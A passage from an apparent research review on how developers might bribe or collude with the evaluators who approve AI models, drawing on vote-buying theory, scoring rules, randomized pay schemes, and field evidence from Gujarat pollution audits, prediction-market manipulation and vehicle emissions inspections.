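Dal Bó proves that this works on committees of any size and under any majority rule short of unanimity. The offers can be secret, because each voter's best choice doesn't depend on what the others were promised. Talking to each other doesn't help the voters unless they can make binding agreements. A briber who can only promise a fixed sum for each yes vote has to compensate a majority in full, and so does one who can see the result but not the individual votes. Even with fixed sums, bribing more members than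 necessary can be cheaper. *Collusion-Proof Vote Buying* explains that each member is then less likely to be decisive and so accepts a smaller bribe.

*DAO Decentralization* (2023) applies the idea to decentralised autonomous organisations (DAOs), online bodies that members govern by voting. The main practical difficulty is coordinating enough voters, and software for buying votes could make that much easier. Newman (2023), in *Decentralization Cheapens Corruptive Majority Attacks*, finds a related problem among cryptocurrency miners. Spreading power among many small miners can make a majority cheaper to bribe, because each miner has little effect on whether an attack succeeds and bears little of the damage.

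### A cost for every false report

The neighbours lose only if the sale goes through, but an evaluator with an accuracy payment loses money by lying even if the lie doesn't change the decision. A briber therefore has to cover that loss.

Suppose a regulator approves a model if at least three of five evaluators report a 0.95 chance of a year without a serious incident. All five believe the chance is 0.85, and each would lose $50,000 in future work if the regulator approved a dangerous model. Without accuracy payments, a developer could promise each evaluator $1 for reporting 0.95, plus $50,000 if that report is decisive. All five would accept, so no single report would be decisive and the developer would pay $5 in total.

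Suppose each evaluator also receives an accuracy payment, with a payment weight of $1 million, scored against what happens after release. The regulator also needs some way to score refused models, such as a later test. Reporting 0.95 instead of 0.85 costs each evaluator $5,000 on average, whether or not the report is decisive, and the developer has to cover that loss for everyone it bribes. Its cheapest plan is to bribe four evaluators, so that none is decisive, for a total of just over $20,000. If it bribed only three, each would be decisive and would want $55,000.

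Dal Bó gives the general price for a committee of three as

smallest total bribe = the smaller of 2(θ + γ) and 3γ

where θ is what each voter loses from the decision and γ is what it costs to cast the wrong vote, whatever the result. For the five evaluators, the same reasoning gives the smaller of 3(θ + γ) and 4γ. Accuracy payments supply γ. A guilty conscience or a risk of prosecution can supply it too.

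Adding evaluators raises the price only if the payer also spends more. The table shows the price of approval when all five evaluators believe 0.85 and have no stake of their own in the decision:

| What approval requires | Payment weight of $1 million each | $1 million divided among the evaluators |
|---|---|---|
| One evaluator reports 0.95 | $5,000 | $5,000 |
| Three of five report 0.95 | $15,000 | $3,000 |
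| The average of five reports is 0.95 | $25,000 | $5,000 |
| All five report 0.95 | $25,000 | $5,000 |

With a fixed budget, replacing one evaluator with a committee of five that decides by majority makes approval cheaper to buy, because the developer needs to bribe only three of them. Requiring all five to agree removes this problem but lets a rival block a safe model by bribing only one evaluator.

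Disagreement among evaluators also helps the developer, which can choose to bribe those closest to the pass line. If the five hold beliefs of 0.94, 0.93, 0.90, 0.85 and 0.80, the developer can bribe the top three for $1,500, even when each has a payment weight of $1 million. A single evaluator with their average belief of 0.884 would cost $2,178 to bribe.

The risk of exposure is a better reason to use several evaluators. If taking a bribe exposes each evaluator to an expected loss of $100,000, the developer has to pay at least $300,000 in total to bribe three of them, however the regulator divides the accuracy payments. Every extra person the developer approaches could also report the offer.

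### Scoring against the majority

Some online systems use the simplest form of peer prediction, which pays people for agreeing with the majority. If everyone expects the others to tell the truth, telling the truth earns the most. *The P + epsilon Attack* (Buterin, 2015) describes a bribe, devised by Andrew Miller, that exploits this rule. The attack is named after the promised amount, which is the usual reward P plus a little more.

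Suppose each of five evaluators earns $10,000 for siding with the majority and nothing otherwise. A developer promises $10,001 to anyone who recommends approval, but only if the majority refuses:

| Evaluator's choice | The others refuse | The others approve |
|---|---|---|
| Refuse | $10,000 | $0 |
| Approve, without the bribe | $0 | $10,000 |
| Approve, with the bribe | $10,001 | $10,000 |

With the bribe on offer, approving pays more in both columns. If the other four evaluators split evenly, either choice earns $10,000, and the developer can add a dollar to make approving pay more. When all five evaluators approve, the developer owes none of the $10,001 payments because the majority has approved.

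Under majority scoring, a false report counts as correct once most evaluators file it, so they lose no pay by lying and the developer has no loss to cover. An accuracy payment avoids this weakness because it scores reports against an independent outcome, so an evaluator who lies loses just as much even if all the others tell the same lie.

The usual remedy is to make everyone put down a deposit that they lose if they vote with the minority. The developer then has to promise more than the deposit plus the reward. Buterin points out that the attack still works and still costs nothing if it succeeds, but the attacker needs enough money to make the promise believable. *Accord* (2026), which describes a system of paid online jurors, acknowledges the same problem. Buying a majority outright requires compensating more than half the jurors for their lost fees and deposits, an expense the attacker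 avoids if a promise to pay only on failure succeeds.

Some systems try to make a captured vote worthless to the people who sold it. Kleros, another online court, can split its token into two versions, according to *Accord*. *Schelling Coin Bribery Bidding Wars* describes how UMA pays voters in a token that would presumably lose value if people saw that the vote was corrupt, though this kind of threat did not stop someone from capturing a vote in 2025.

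The zero price applies to people who care only about money and believe the briber's promise. Buterin notes that Bitcoin-style mining has the same flaw in theory but has survived, perhaps because enough participants are altruistic. A briber also needs a way to make the promise binding, such as a software contract or a trusted go-between. That is easier with anonymous online voters than with five known evaluation organisations, any of which could report the offer to the police.

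### SIGIL's deposits

AI agents load "skills", packages of instructions and tools that outsiders write. *Sealing the Audit-Runtime Gap for LLM Skills* (Shen, Feng and colleagues, 2026) proposes a registry called SIGIL in which auditors must approve each skill. At least five auditors put down deposits and vote, and the votes of more reputable auditors carry more weight. SIGIL approves the skill if "safe" votes make up at least 60% of the total weight. Auditors who agree with the result earn up to a base amount, while those who disagree lose twice the base amount.

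Shen and colleagues conclude that honest auditing is the only stable strategy, even if developers offer bribes. They consider one auditor at a time, assuming that the other 19 vote honestly, so the bribed auditor is certain to be in the minority, and that the bribe is smaller than the lost deposit. Under those assumptions, refusing the bribe is obviously best. But a developer would gain nothing by bribing an auditor who is sure to be outvoted, so the analysis leaves out the bribe that a sensible developer would offer.

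In the simulation, an auditor earns 0.56 tokens for a vote that matches the final verdict and loses 1.12 for one that doesn't. Suppose five auditors with equal, full reputations are judging a malicious skill, so three "safe" votes are enough to approve it. The developer promises 1.70 tokens to anyone who votes "safe" if SIGIL still rejects the skill. An auditor who expects rejection would earn 0.56 tokens by voting honestly and 0.58 by voting "safe", which is the bribe minus the penalty. An auditor who expects approval would earn 0.56 by voting "safe" and lose 1.12 by voting honestly. All five therefore have a reason to vote "safe", and if they do, the developer pays nothing. If the plan fails, at most two auditors voted "safe", so the developer owes no more than 3.40 tokens. Larger deposits would increase the amount it has to promise, but it would still pay nothing if the bribe succeeded.

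Shen and colleagues also simulated 600 rounds of auditing with 15 honest auditors and five malicious ones. Fully honest auditors ended with 189 tokens, up from 100, while auditors who voted correctly only 30% of the time ended with none. This is good evidence that a dishonest minority would lose money under SIGIL's rules. But the simulation fixes in advance who is honest, so it provides little evidence about bribery.

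Another SIGIL rule offers more protection. If someone later shows that a skill is malicious and a new audit reverses the decision, the auditors who approved it lose 1.12 tokens each, and those who dissented share 40% of that money. Suppose four of the five auditors approve a malicious skill. Dissenting brings an immediate penalty, so, leaving reputation aside, the fifth does better by dissenting only if the chance of a reversal is above about 58%. Honesty would pay more often if the later check were more reliable or if dissent brought no immediate penalty. The developer might also try to bribe the auditors in the second audit.

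### Collusion among evaluators

When evaluators are paid separately for accuracy, those who disagree can profit by coordinating their reports. Neyman and Roughgarden (2021), in *Strictly Proper Contract Functions Can Be Arbitrage-Free*, give the example of three forecasters who put the chance of rain at 40%, 50% and 90%. If all three report 60%, their squared errors add up to less than if they had reported honestly, whether or not it rains. With a payment weight of $1 million each, they receive an extra $70,000 in total and can divide it so that everyone gains.

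This can make a bribe cheaper. The same three forecasters could all report 63.7% and receive at least as much in total as they would for honest reports. Someone who wanted to raise their average forecast from 60% to 63.7% could therefore do so without paying them, by helping them coordinate. The identical reports would also hide the forecasters' disagreement from the payer, who might have asked for more tests after seeing it.

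With two evaluators, the payer can prevent this by giving each one their own score minus the other's. The two payments always add up to zero, so the pair cannot gain together. For m evaluators, Neyman and Roughgarden prove that the following payment makes a guaranteed profit from collusion impossible:

payment = own score − (m − 1)² × score of the others' average report + α × probability the others gave, on average, to what happened

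The constant α must be negative or very large. The first two terms make the total payment to any group of colluders depend only on the average of their reports. If the colluders change that average, the last term makes them lose money under at least one outcome. Each evaluator can affect only their own score, so honesty is still best for anyone acting alone.

The contract is expensive to use against bribery. With five evaluators, it gives the score of the other four's average 16 times as much weight as the evaluator's own score. If the payer kept the gap between the highest and lowest possible payments about the same as before, lying would cost the evaluator only about a seventeenth as much.

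It also allows collusion that is profitable on average, though the profit isn't guaranteed. Suppose five evaluators each have a payment weight of $1 million and believe a probability is 0.50. If all of them report 1, each loses an average of $125,000 on their own score but gains $2 million because the others are less accurate. Any one of them could earn more by breaking the agreement and reporting honestly, so they need someone to enforce it, and a briber might be willing to.

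*Strictly Proper Scoring Mechanisms Without Expected Arbitrage* (Edwards, 2024) proposes solving this by pairing evaluators at random and paying each their own score minus their partner's. The proof covers only colluders who are paired with each other. If two colluders who believe 0.40 and 0.60 are each paired with an outsider, they can both report 0.50 and gain $10,000 in total, whatever the outcome. Random pairing therefore reduces the profit from collusion but doesn't eliminate it.

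### Bonds and rewards

Economists who study corrupt inspectors usually try to make the bribe itself expensive instead of scoring a forecast. Becker and Stigler (1974), in *Law Enforcement, Malfeasance, and the Compensation of Enforcers*, proposed paying enforcers enough to make honesty worthwhile and recovering the cost through an entrance fee. The fee works like a bond that an honest enforcer gets back over time and a corrupt one forfeits if caught. If G is the most that anyone would pay as a bribe and π is the chance of catching the evaluator, the bond has to be at least

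bond = G/π

A bond of $10 million is therefore enough to deter a $1 million bribe with a 10% chance of detection. Like the risk of prosecution, it can deter small lies as well as large ones. But a developer that would gain $1 billion from approval could offer a bribe of up to that amount, and deterring it would take a $10 billion bond at the same chance of detection. Few evaluators could put up even $10 million, although an insurer might do it for them. If the holder of the bond can keep a forfeited bond, it also has a reason to accuse honest evaluators of corruption.

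In *Corruptible Law Enforcers*, Mookherjee and Png (1995) modelled a factory and a pollution inspector and found that a higher penalty for corruption could increase pollution, because the hope of a bribe gives the inspector a reason to look for violations. They still conclude that bribery is an inefficient way to encourage effort and that society should eliminate corruption.

The payer can reward the inspector for producing evidence instead of punishing them for hiding it. According to *Turning Bribes into Lemons* (Stapenhurst and Clausen, 2026), the economist Jean Tirole developed the first model of a supervisor who could be bribed by the supervised party in 1986. In such models, the reward has to match the largest bribe. Stapenhurst and Clausen imagine a developer who would make £10 million from a hotel that might harm wildlife. If the regulator offers the auditor £10.1 million for evidence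 of harm, the developer cannot afford to outbid it. The regulator doesn't need to catch anyone taking a bribe, but it has to pay £10.1 million every time the auditor finds evidence.

### Keeping the pay secret

A briber who doesn't know what an evaluator stands to lose has to guess how much to offer. *Making Corruption Harder* (Ortner and Chassang, 2017) shows that whoever pays the evaluator's wage can use this uncertainty to save money. In its model, a company can break a rule and then bribe the inspector to destroy the evidence. An inspector who is caught loses their pay, so if every inspector is paid the same amount, preventing bribery requires paying each at least the company's gain divided by the chance of detection.

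Suppose a developer would gain $1 million by breaking a safety rule and lose $2 million if the evaluator reported it, and the chance of catching a bribed evaluator is 10%. Fixed pay would have to be $10 million to prevent bribery. The payer could instead pay a randomly chosen half of the evaluators $10 million each and the rest nothing, without telling the developer which evaluators are paid. A tiny bribe would then succeed only half of the time, so the $1 million gain would be offset by an even chance of losing $2 million. A bribe of just over $1 million would work on everyone, but it would use up the gain. The developer therefore has no reason to break the rule, and the average pay is only $5 million.

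The best distribution, which also pays some evaluators amounts between zero and $10 million, lowers the average to about $3.1 million. Ortner and Chassang find that random pay cuts the cost by more than half whenever the penalty is at least twice the gain from breaking the rule. They compare random pay to a New York operation in which police officers posed as electrical inspectors and arrested contractors who tried to bribe them.

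Secretly varying evaluators' pay can backfire if they already differ in how much they dislike taking bribes. The developer then faces uncertainty even when everyone's pay is equal. Ortner and Chassang prove that equal pay works better if, within the relevant range, strong scruples are more common than weak ones. Paying some evaluators less would make them easier to bribe, and the extra deterrence from paying others more would not make up for it.

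Random pay deters a company from breaking the rule, but Stapenhurst and Clausen point out that an imperfect inspection can still produce bad evidence against a company that complied. Once that evidence exists, the company always does better by offering at least a small bribe, because some inspectors might accept. This is a serious limitation for AI evaluation, where a careful developer can still end up with a dangerous model and an unfavorable test result.

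Their solution is for the regulator to give the auditor and the hotel developer each a secret random number between 0 and 1. If the auditor produces the evidence, the regulator refuses the hotel and compares the numbers. If one side's number is at least twice the other's, that side wins £10.1 million. Each side wins a quarter of the time, so the regulator pays £5.05 million on average, half the fixed reward.

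The bribe fails, even though the two sides could apparently do better by hiding the evidence and splitting the £10 million profit. Someone with the highest possible number would win half of the time by refusing, which is worth £5.05 million, compared with £5 million from an equal split, so people with very high numbers refuse. Anyone still willing to deal must have a lower number, so people with the next-highest numbers refuse too, and this continues until nobody accepts.

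A criminal go-between who learned both numbers could defeat this simple version. Stapenhurst and Clausen therefore make the winning margin random too, which blocks every such deal at the same average cost. They prove that no cheaper scheme works when neither side can be made to pay a penalty. The cost falls to 1/n of the fixed reward when n people would all have to agree to hide the evidence. With four auditors and the developer, the cost would be about £2.02 million. Extra evaluators help here because any one of them can expose the problem, whereas under a majority vote the briber can ignore some of them.

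The scheme works best for evidence that an auditor can destroy but not invent, such as a recording of a model helping with a weapon. A judgement that a model is "probably unsafe" would be much easier to fake for the prize. The scheme also sometimes pays the developer after a refusal, which weakens the developer's incentive to make the product safe. The regulator can reduce this problem by giving the auditor better odds of winning the prize, which adds about 1% to the cost in the hotel example. For an AI developer with $1 billion at stake, even the basic version would cost just over $500 million on average for each refusal based on an auditor's evidence.

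A payer could also keep the size of accuracy payments secret, privately giving some evaluators a payment weight of $100,000 and others $10 million. Honest reporting would still be best for all of them, but moving a report from 0.85 to 0.95 would cost a briber $500 with the smaller weight and $50,000 with the larger. The briber would not know which weight applied unless evaluators could show their contracts. Stapenhurst and Clausen suggest giving players fake cards as well as real ones, and a payer could do the same with contracts so that evaluators could not prove which one was genuine.

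## Experiments: paying inspectors for accuracy and trying to move forecasts

The most relevant experiments involve pollution audits, betting markets, and games in which people can take bribes. In Gujarat, India, reforms that included paying auditors for accuracy cut false reports of compliance by about 80%. The evidence from betting markets is less reassuring, because a trade costing a few dollars can shift a forecast for weeks.

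### Pollution audits in Gujarat

Since 1996, Gujarat has required factories with high pollution potential to submit a yearly environmental audit. The factory chooses and pays a private auditor, who visits three times, measures air and water pollution, and reports to the factory and the state regulator. With the regulator's help, Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues tested a different system for two years (*Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, 2013).

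Under the old system, an audit firm could not work for the same factory more than three years in a row, and the regulator could ban firms that filed inaccurate reports. Despite these safeguards, many auditors were evidently skipping some of the measurements. Factories that stayed in the old system paid an average of about 24,000 rupees ($480) for an audit, while a proper audit of a textile factory, the most common type in the study, cost around 40,000 rupees.

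The study covered all 473 factories that needed this kind of audit in the regions of Ahmedabad and Surat. The researchers randomly selected 233 of them for a new system with four parts:

1. The researchers assigned each factory an auditor at random.
2. A central pool paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees ($900), enough to cover the work and leave a small profit.
3. Staff from engineering colleges made unannounced visits to repeat a random 20% of the auditors' readings. These were the back-checks.
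4. In the second year, auditors' pay depended on how closely their readings matched the back-checks. The most accurate half of the auditors received 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000, so the average stayed the same.

Near the end of the second year, the researchers also ordered back-checks at some of the 240 factories in the old system, without warning the auditors. The auditors had reported that 93% of these factories met the legal limit for suspended particles, a form of air pollution, but the back-checks found that 59% exceeded it. Nearly three quarters of the auditors' readings were between 75% and 100% of the limit, compared with 19% of the back-check readings. Across all pollutants, auditors falsely reported about 29% of readings as compliant.

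Some of this gap could be innocent, because factories knew when the auditor was coming and could run more cleanly that day, whereas the back-checks were unannounced. But factories can't control their emissions precisely enough to explain why so many readings were just below the limit.

Under the new system, the share of readings that auditors falsely reported as compliant fell by 23 percentage points, or about 80%. Some cheating probably continued, since 39% of the auditors' particle readings were still just below the limit, compared with 14% of the back-checks. Several audit firms worked under both systems at once and reported more pollution under the new one, so the improvement did not come only from more honest firms joining the scheme.

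Factories in the new system also polluted less. About six months after the last audits, their average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower than that of factories in the old system. Most of the reduction was in water pollution at the dirtiest factories, and the share of readings within the legal limits barely changed. This fits how the regulator punished violations. It threatened closure or cut off utilities in over 70% of cases where pollution was more than ten times the limit, but in fewer than 10% where it was less than 1.5 times the limit. The size of the average reduction is uncertain because it depends partly on a few very dirty factories in the old system. When the researchers capped the highest 1% of readings, the reduction fell to 0.11 standard deviations.

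Duflo and colleagues estimate that the new system cost about $1,300 per factory, including the factories' own spending on pollution control, and produced benefits of about $7,300. They call these figures far from definitive.

### How much of the improvement came from accuracy pay

The researchers had too few factories to test each reform separately, so they introduced them as a package. The 80% fall therefore reflects the whole package, not accuracy pay alone. The reforms also depend on each other. Auditors could keep the higher fee and still invent readings if there were no back-checks, and a reputation for leniency would still win them clients if they were not randomly assigned to factories.

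Accuracy pay began a year after the other three reforms, which provides some evidence of its separate effect. During the first year, reported pollution gradually fell at factories in the new system, probably because they were becoming cleaner. When accuracy pay began, reported pollution at these factories jumped by 0.26 standard deviations relative to factories in the old system, about as much as the initial effect of the other reforms.

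A sudden jump at the expected time is good evidence, but the researchers did not randomly choose which auditors would receive accuracy pay. The group of auditors in the new system also changed, from 18 firms in the first year to 27 in the second. And the researchers used first-year readings to show auditors how the formula would score them, which may have worked as a warning even without the money.

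There is weaker evidence that back-checks had an effect of their own. Auditors in the old system reported more accurately after one of their clients had a back-check, presumably because they realized it could happen again. Higher income alone does not explain the improvement under the new system, because firms that worked under both systems had the extra money but still reported less truthfully under the old one.

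The bonus was also much cruder than a proper scoring rule. It depended on an auditor's average result, so readings that were too high could offset readings that were too low. A false report reduced the bonus only if a back-check caught it and the error moved the auditor into a lower pay group, so an auditor safely in the top half could sell an occasional false report without losing any bonus.

### Why other traders might correct a manipulated price

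In a prediction market, people trade contracts that pay, say, $1 if an event happens, so a price of 60 cents can serve as a forecast of about 60%. Traders who move the price closer to the truth make money on average, so the market in effect pays anyone for accuracy. A manipulator who wants a higher forecast can push the price up by buying contracts.

The standard reply is that the manipulator's losses attract informed traders. Suppose the true chance is 60% and a manipulator pushes the price to 70 cents. Anyone who knows the true chance can sell at 70 cents and expect to make 10 cents per contract. Hanson and Oprea (2009), in *A manipulator can aid prediction market accuracy*, add that these potential profits give people a reason to research the question. In their model, other traders correct for the price they expect the manipulator to want, so a predictable bias has no effect. Greater uncertainty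 about the manipulator's target can make the price more accurate, because it increases the rewards for being informed.

This protection is missing when a developer bribes a single evaluator. Nobody else can make money by correcting the report.

Early laboratory experiments mostly supported the optimistic view. *Affecting Policy by Manipulating Prediction Markets* (Deck, Lin and Porter, 2011) describes one by Hanson, Oprea and Porter in which traders held different clues that together revealed what an asset was worth. The experimenters paid some traders extra if the median price was higher. The other traders knew which way these traders wanted to push the price and allowed for it, so the manipulation failed. Manipulators also failed in a later experiment that paid them a bonus for misleading people who were using the market to make forecasts.

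In both experiments, the manipulators had to bear their own trading losses, a restraint that Deck and colleagues removed. In their markets, eight traders received clues about whether an asset was worth 0 or 100, and each clue had a two-thirds chance of being right. Most rounds of one version also included a manipulator who knew the asset's value and held a third of all the cash. A separate group of forecasters watched the market but could not trade, and the manipulator's pay depended only on how much the forecasters invested in the wrong outcome.

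Without a manipulator, the correlation between the average price and the best estimate from all the clues was 0.69 in one version and 0.59 in another with more cash. In the version with manipulators, it was 0.02, so the price was useless as a forecast. The outstanding offers to buy and sell still contained some information. Each version used only one group of eight traders, so differences between the groups may explain part of the result.

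The forecasters were honest and paid for accuracy, but the manipulator misled them by corrupting the evidence they relied on. A developer could similarly mislead honest, well-paid evaluators by controlling what they see.

### Moving real markets for a few dollars

In *How manipulable are prediction markets?*, Rasooly and Rozzi (2025) tried to move prices in 817 markets on Manifold, a website where users bet with a currency they could convert into donations to charity. For each market, they randomly chose whether to raise the price by five percentage points, lower it by five or leave it alone. They excluded any market that would have cost more than about $2 to move.

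The trades opened a ten-point gap between the markets they pushed up and those they pushed down. The gap was 7.5 points after a week, 6.9 points after 30 days and 5.6 points after 60 days, so other traders had undone less than half of the manipulation by then.

Some markets corrected themselves faster than others:

| Feature of the market | Share of the shift undone after a week, with the feature | Without it |
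|---|---|---|
| At least the median number of traders | 33% | 17% |
| Same question on Metaculus, another forecasting site | 47% | 23% |
| Some trading in the previous 24 hours | 51% | 19% |

Only the difference for recent trading is statistically significant at the 5% level, and the researchers could not assign these features at random. But the pattern makes sense, because a busy market has more people who might notice a wrong price, and an outside forecast gives them something to check it against.

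The researchers repeated the experiment in 110 Manifold markets with a currency that users could exchange for dollars. They moved each price by four points at an average cost of $15.72. The gap narrowed over the next six days, but average prices remained higher in the markets they had pushed up.

The trades cost even less than the amount spent on them, because the researchers received contracts in return. Suppose the correct price was 50 cents and a $15.72 trade raised it to 54 cents. Under the simplest version of the site's pricing formula, the contracts would be worth about $15.11 on average, so the expected loss would be about 60 cents. A trader who pushed the price back to 50 cents could expect to gain the same 60 cents, which would hardly pay for any research. The argument that losses attract informed traders is therefore weak when the losses are this small.

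Informed traders may also leave part of a shift in place. In a simulation by Rasooly and Rozzi, 11 traders with different beliefs undid only about 40% of a five-point shift because they were unwilling to risk too much money betting against it. When traders based their beliefs entirely on the market price, they undid none of it.

Larger markets may not solve the problem. Rasooly and Rozzi suggest, but have not tested, that a shift of the same size could last longer in a very large market, because it would cost more to undo and other traders might take an expensive trade as a sign of inside knowledge. They also made only one trade in each market, whereas a determined manipulator could keep trading. A manipulator trying to influence a decision needs the price to stay wrong only until the decision is made.

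The argument also fails when traders can influence the event. *On Manipulation in Prediction Markets When Participants Influence Outcomes Directly* (Chakraborty and Das, 2014) models two traders who bet on an outcome they jointly decide. If the second trader is likely enough to trade, the first moves the price to a fixed level that lets them share the profit. That price reveals little of what the first trader knows. A market on whether a model will pass a safety review would have this weakness if the reviewers could trade in it.

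Even a failed manipulation can do harm. In *Manipulation and (mis)trust in prediction markets* (2021), Choo, Kaplan and Zultan found that experimental participants acting as managers relied too little on market prices when manipulators were present. Suspicion of manipulation alone also led to worse decisions. A regulator could similarly dismiss an honest safety report because it suspected a bribe.

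### Bribery games

Laboratory bribery games test more directly whether better pay makes people refuse bribes. In van Veldhuizen's game, participants played public officials who could take a bribe and then choose an action that helped the briber but took money from a charity. Experienced officials on low wages accepted 91% of bribes, while those on high wages accepted 38%. The better-paid officials were also less likely to choose the harmful action.

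This is a large effect, but the officials received fixed wages, so it does not show how people would respond to accuracy payments.

In *Can Corruption Be Studied in the Lab?* (2008), Armantier and Boly asked people to mark 20 exam papers. The eleventh came with money and a request to find few mistakes. They ran the experiment in a laboratory in Montreal and as an apparently ordinary marking job in Ouagadougou, Burkina Faso, where the markers learned it was an experiment only after finishing.

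Higher wages made markers less likely to take the bribe in both cities, but better-paid markers who did take it were more likely to help the briber. A larger bribe made no difference in Montreal, but in Ouagadougou it increased corruption, and those who took it were more likely to give the briber a passing grade. Laboratory games may therefore underestimate what a briber can achieve by offering more.

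Monitoring with possible penalties had no significant effect on whether markers took the bribe. Bribe-takers usually marked the remaining nine papers less accurately, but under monitoring they marked them more accurately, perhaps to reduce the penalty they expected. An evaluator could use the same tactic under any payment based on average accuracy, including the one in Gujarat, by taking a bribe for one report and being extra careful with the others.

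In *Bribery*, Gneezy, Saccardo and van Veldhuizen (2016) found, both in the laboratory and in an Indian market, that people did what a briber wanted out of greed rather than a sense of obligation to return a favor. This supports the idea that a large enough accuracy payment could outweigh a bribe. People who felt obliged might distort a report even when this cost them more than the bribe was worth.

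### Larger stakes and slower outcomes

The accuracy bonus in Gujarat was small compared with what some factories stood to lose. An auditor who dropped from the top pay group to the bottom lost 17,500 rupees ($350) per audit. In the year before the study, about 10% of the factories had their utilities cut off at least once. A factory facing a cutoff would presumably have paid much more than $350 for a clean report.

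Duflo and colleagues measured false readings but did not observe bribes. The improvement could mean that auditors refused money from factories, or that few factories offered any. The regulator had largely ignored audits under the old system, so some factories may not have thought a false report was worth buying. Auditors may also have cared more about keeping their certification than about earning the bonus. The experiment provides much better evidence that the reforms reduce routine false reporting than that they would prevent a large bribe for one crucial report.

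In these experiments, the manipulator in Deck and colleagues' markets most resembled a determined briber, with plenty of cash and no reason to worry about losing it. This manipulator succeeded, even though the prize was at most $12.50 per round. None of the experiments tested whether accuracy payments large enough, in theory, to stop a bribe would work against a briber with millions of dollars at stake, and none tested the payment budgets in Wüthrich and colleagues' theorems.

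These experiments also produced outcomes quickly. Half of the back-checks in Gujarat took place within ten days of the audit, and each round of Deck and colleagues' markets lasted three minutes. An evaluator whose payment depends on incidents over the next year would weigh a bribe today against money that might not arrive until long after the model's release.

Gujarat's auditors also reported far more often than AI evaluators do. Their reports contained more than 13,000 pollution readings over two years, enough to reveal a pattern of false reporting. An AI evaluator who assesses a few major models a year would provide much less evidence of such a pattern.

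For AI, the nearest equivalent of a back-check would be a retest by a second team. Auditors and back-checkers in Gujarat used the same equipment and standard procedures, but two AI evaluation teams might honestly disagree because their methods differed. Accuracy pay could then reward the first team for guessing the second team's methods. Duflo and colleagues also warn that their results might have been weaker over a longer period if back-checkers had begun to collude with auditors.

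## Observation: what happens when the inspected party pays

In many trades, as in Gujarat before the reforms, customers choose and pay their own inspectors. Records from these trades show that paying customers tend to get better reports, but researchers rarely find outright bribes. Where they can estimate a bribe, as in Mexico City's vehicle tests, it is about as large as the inspector's fee.

### Bribes at Mexico City's smog checks

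In 2003, drivers in Mexico City had to pass an emissions test twice a year and could choose among 80 licensed centres, nearly all of them private. Oliva (2015), in *Environmental Regulations and Corruption*, estimated that 9.6% of car owners paid about $20 to get around the rules.

Nobody recorded these bribes, so Oliva looked for traces of them in the test results. A computer reads the emissions directly, so technicians can't type in a false number. A bribed technician instead tests a clean car twice and files the second reading under the briber's number plate. The records then show two different cars, tested one after the other in the same lane, with almost identical emissions. In a 2012 working paper version of the study, Oliva found statistically significant signs of this trick at 63 of the 80 centres. A year before the tests in the study, undercover reporters took a dirty car to seven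 centres and bought a pass at six of them, for $5 to $40.

Oliva used the centres with the fewest signs of cheating as a benchmark to estimate how often each kind of car would pass honestly. Cars passed 75.9% of the time at those centres and 78.6% overall. If the honest rate were the same everywhere, this gap would mean that owners bribed their way through about 11% of tests. A model that also uses the pattern of failures and retests gives 9.6% for older cars. Oliva considers this a lower bound, because the benchmark centres may have attracted cleaner cars. Using different benchmark centres raises the estimate to 14%.

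Oliva's model gives an average bribe of 193 pesos ($18), on top of a test fee of 175 pesos ($16). Oliva assumes that centres compete on bribes as they would on any price. If so, the bribe roughly equals what cheating costs the centre, including the risk of getting caught. Technicians received no accuracy payments, so the bribe did not have to make up for losing one.

Owners had little reason to pay larger bribes. Oliva estimates that an owner who skipped the test could expect to lose about 520 pesos, allowing for the chance of escaping the fine. Bribing a technician on the first visit cost between 474 and 519 pesos, including the fee and the owner's time. On average, an owner whose car was certain to fail therefore saved at most about 45 pesos ($4) by bribing a technician instead of skipping the test.

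A small accuracy penalty could therefore remove much of this trade. If the city retested one car in ten and charged the technician 450 pesos for each pass that failed the retest, cheating would cost an extra 45 pesos per car on average. Honest technicians would sometimes pay too, because emissions vary from test to test. Oliva cites a study from Phoenix in which 8% of cars that had passed would have failed an immediate retest. At that rate, the penalty would cost an honest technician about 4 pesos per pass. But many owners who could no longer afford a bribe would probably skip the test, leaving their cars just as dirty.

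### New York garages that compete on leniency

An inspector can also pass a bad car without taking a bribe, in the hope that the driver will come back. *Customer-Driven Misconduct* (Bennett, Pierce and colleagues, 2013) studied 28 million emissions tests at 11,423 garages in New York State between 2007 and 2010. The state fixed the price of a test at about $27 in and around New York City and $11 elsewhere, so garages could not attract customers by charging less.

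Each additional competitor within 0.2 miles raised a garage's pass rate by 0.07 percentage points, or 0.09 after the researchers allowed for differences between cars and neighbourhoods. Only about 7% of cars fail, so one more competitor means that about one more in every 100 cars that should fail will pass. This effect is small compared with total cheating. Bennett and colleagues cite estimates from California, Mexico and New York that inspectors fraudulently pass between 20% and 50% of the cars that should fail.

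Several patterns suggest that garages were competing for customers. Garages that tested only their own fleets did not become more lenient when other garages were nearby. Competition had little effect on results for luxury cars, whose owners are less likely to switch garages, and a larger effect on results for cars that were easier to pass dishonestly. A mechanic can erase a car's stored fault codes just before the test, but the car's computer then needs time to repeat its checks. New York allowed two incomplete checks on cars made before 2001 and only one on newer cars, which made the trick easier on the older ones.

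A garage that failed a car risked losing the driver's future repair work. Drivers whose cars failed were 11% less likely to return to the same garage the following year. Bennett and colleagues give the example of a 2006 Jeep that needs over $2,200 of service and repairs a year, half of which is typically gross profit for the garage. About 42% of drivers returned for their next test, so an 11% drop means roughly one failed driver in 20 went elsewhere because of the result. If each of those drivers also took $1,100 of annual profit with them, a failed test cost the garage $55 on average, two to five times the fee.

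The risk of punishment was low. In 2010, the state revoked the licences of 66 garages and suspended those of another 109, about 1.5% of the total. Bennett and colleagues say that undercover investigations have rarely found bribes to individual inspectors, who mostly earn an hourly wage. Inspectors who change jobs also tend to adopt the pass rate of their new garage, which suggests the leniency comes from the business. An accuracy bonus for the inspector might do little if the garage's owner could still press them to keep customers happy.

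Inspectors can also respond quickly to a new standard. Pierce and Snyder's *Discretion and manipulation by experts* found that when a state tightened its emissions limits, over half of the vehicles that should then have been at risk of failing passed immediately. As in Gujarat, test results changed abruptly at the legal limit.

### When customers choose lenient inspectors

If customers know which inspectors are lenient, pass rates alone can be badly misleading. Suppose two garages each test 100 cars, and 20 of the 200 should fail. The strict garage fails every bad car, and the lenient one passes half of the bad cars it tests.

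| Where the 20 bad cars go | Pass rate at the strict garage | Pass rate at the lenient garage |
|---|---|---|
| 10 to each garage | 90% | 95% |
| 4 to the strict garage, 16 to the lenient one | 96% | 92% |

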